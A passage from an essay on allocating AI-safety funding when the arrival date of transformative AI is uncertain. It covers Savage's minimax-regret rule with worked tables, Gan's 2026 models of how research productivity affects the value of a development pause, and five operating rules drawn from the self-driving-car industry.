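Planners who do not trust any set of probabilities can choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in a given case and what the best plan for that case would have achieved.

| Mix | Within 3 years | 3 to 10 years | Later | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
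| Best plan for each case | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 27, 35, 37 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 74, 15, 10 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| 40, 18.5, 41.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| All quick work | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

The rule puts 40% into quick work, 18.5% into five-year projects and 41.5% into training. It gives less to five-year projects than the 27/35/37 mix does. Those projects have their largest advantage over the other work in the middle case, but regret there is small under any balanced mix, so the rule ignores that case and balances regret between early and late arrival. A planner who maximized expected value would choose the same mix only after assigning a probability of 61% to early arrival, 39% to late arrival and zero to the middle case.

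In this example, the rule works as insurance and loses little of the possible value, 2% on the 30/40/30 forecast and 8% on the 60/30/10 one. But it divides the budget the same way whatever the evidence shows. If the probabilities were 90, 8 and 2%, it would still put 60% of the budget into slower work and lose 29% of the possible value.

Ord objects to letting a less formal kind of regret guide decisions. He told 80,000 Hours that people too often ask, "Is there some chance I feel like a chump?" He would feel terrible if transformative AI arrived while a publisher was typesetting a book that had taken him five years, but he thinks writing it could still have been the right choice.

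Savage's rule at least counts regret on both sides. Someone who imagines only the unfinished book overlooks the opposite failure, in which governments become willing to delay superintelligence but nobody has prepared a treaty or a safer way to build AI. Ord's objection still partly applies to the rule, which, like the feeling of regret, can give an unlikely disappointment as much weight as a likely one. The rule is more useful for checking a plan than for choosing one. If a plan's worst possible regret is large, its funder should ask whether the probabilities behind the plan are good enough to justify it.

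### Whether extra time brings protection

Two economic models from November 2026 show how much the high payoffs for late arrival depend on the assumption that researchers would use the extra years well.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company moving from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. The model uses the AI Futures Project's judgements that, at full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Each month of running the current system adds risk, as does each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk.

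If the company stops for a short time and then resumes its old path, each month of delay reduces total danger by

m × A − w

Here A is the danger still ahead, m is the protection that a month of research adds, and w is the danger of running the current system for that month. If the total danger is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to a total danger of 1.386. At the start, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, and a month's delay reduces the total danger by about 0.117. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the delay only adds danger.

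The table applies this model to a one-year pause at the start. Gan gives the 40% figure, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe after the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Half of Gan's assumption | 57% |
| Gan's assumption | 40% |
| Twice Gan's assumption | 17% |

Gan assumed the 40%, choosing the productivity of research so that the pause would match the AI Futures Project's guess about what a system of outside risk assessment could achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a year of safety research cuts later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan's figure is the same, but the two papers don't independently confirm each other. Both build on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

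A pause could help even if the company learned nothing during it, as long as its computing power kept growing. The company would then pass through the most dangerous stages faster, which lowers the risk by 4.7 points in Gan's example. But the pause would raise the risk if moving faster made each step dangerous enough.

Delay also becomes less useful as AI improves. By about month 16 of 18, the danger of running the current system for another month outweighs the benefit of ordinary safety research. Earlier research protects people for longer, unless its findings stop applying to stronger systems. If half of the early knowledge became obsolete and research on stronger systems were three times as productive, the best time to start a year-long pause would be around month 9.

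Low research productivity can make a regulator's limits impossible to meet. Suppose a regulator caps the monthly danger at the level in Gan's example and allows at most a year's delay. The final system would have to become about 57 times safer, which takes 5.8 halvings of the danger. If the company uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The company has 30 months, counting the original 18 and the year's delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 / 30), no plan can meet both limits, even if the company uses no computing power to build the stronger systems.

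A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines what a regulator loses by committing before anyone knows how productive research is. It uses the regret rule to pick one fixed division of computing power for 13 possible versions of safety research. In ten of them, the regulator ends up within 0.28 percentage points of the risk it could have reached with full knowledge. In the other three, safety work also makes AI more capable, and the gap can reach 5.9 points at the paper's main budget if customers can use all the computing power that research later frees. Risk can be high even when regret is low. With known productivity, the best fixed division at that budget still leaves a 58% risk of catastrophe.

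Driverless cars also show that more time does not guarantee a working product. Motional used its pause to replace its software and then launched, while Apple spent ten years on its car and never opened a service. For the invented funder, halving the payoffs after 10 years raises the best share of the portfolio for quick work from 27% to 43%. Before counting on a long wait, a funder should ask grantees for evidence that last year's research made some system safer.

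### Operating rules from the self-driving record

A well-divided budget can still fail if the organization runs out of money or cannot change course. The history of driverless cars suggests five rules, each with a drawback.

**A reserve should outlast the median date.** Nuro's reserve from 2021 lasted long enough for the company to find a new business. In the runway model, a group whose money ends at its median date has only an even chance of lasting until AI arrives. The drawback of saving is unfinished work if AI comes early. With square-root returns, a group that saves half its money for after year three does only 71% as much good if AI arrives before then as it would have by spending everything earlier. A reserve is also useful only if nobody else can take it back. Saving would have hurt OpenAI's Superalignment team, because the company controlled its computing power and closed the team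 before it could have used any reserve.

**A second funder can keep a project alive if the first leaves.** Motional survived Aptiv's exit because Hyundai kept paying. Suppose each of two funders has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that both leave is 1% if their decisions are unrelated, but it approaches 10% if they react to the same news. Ford and Volkswagen left Argo in the same month. Extra funders also take up managers' time and can disagree about the goal. SoftBank, for example, funded Uber's self-driving unit and then pressed Uber to rethink it. A project with an unpopular long-term plan may do better with one patient owner, as Zoox did with Amazon.

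**Each stage should produce something useful.** Mobileye sells driver assistance while it works on driverless cars, so it still has income if driverless cars are delayed. For a safety group, the equivalent is a test or monitoring tool that developers can use now, as in Google DeepMind's anytime approach. Finishing and maintaining such tools takes time from deeper research. Following this rule would have hurt Google's car project, which might have kept working on its highway assistant instead of the driverless system that became Waymo.

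**Planners can write down in advance what would make them shift effort.** After the San Francisco crash, Cruise's executives were preoccupied with hostile news stories when they decided not to ground the fleet. A rule written months earlier would have been harder to argue away. Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make planners rethink long timelines: AI completing software projects that take several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI's system could handle well-defined research tasks of up to a few days, so the first had not clearly happened. Only the AI companies have good data on the second.

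Someone has to collect this evidence often, and Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly checks would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. Changing course also destroys some value. In the invented example, moving from the 27/35/37 mix to the 74/15/10 mix recovers a 12% loss, so the move is worthwhile only if it destroys less than 12% of the value. A badly chosen trigger can do more harm than having none. If Alphabet had promised to close Waymo once its Phoenix service was 18 months late, it would have closed Waymo about four months before the service opened to the public.

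**A safety group should not promise a single year in public.** Ford's promise of driverless cars in 2021 left no room for an ordinary delay. A range of dates with probabilities leaves that room, but it is less exciting to donors and new staff, and it gives outsiders less to check. Following this rule would have hurt Tesla, which sold "Full Self-Driving" partly on the expectation that the cars would soon drive themselves. That expectation benefited Tesla at the expense of customers, who are still waiting. A safety group can keep most of the benefit of a deadline by publishing targets that are less than a year away and that outsiders can test, while giving only a range for when transformative AI will arrive.
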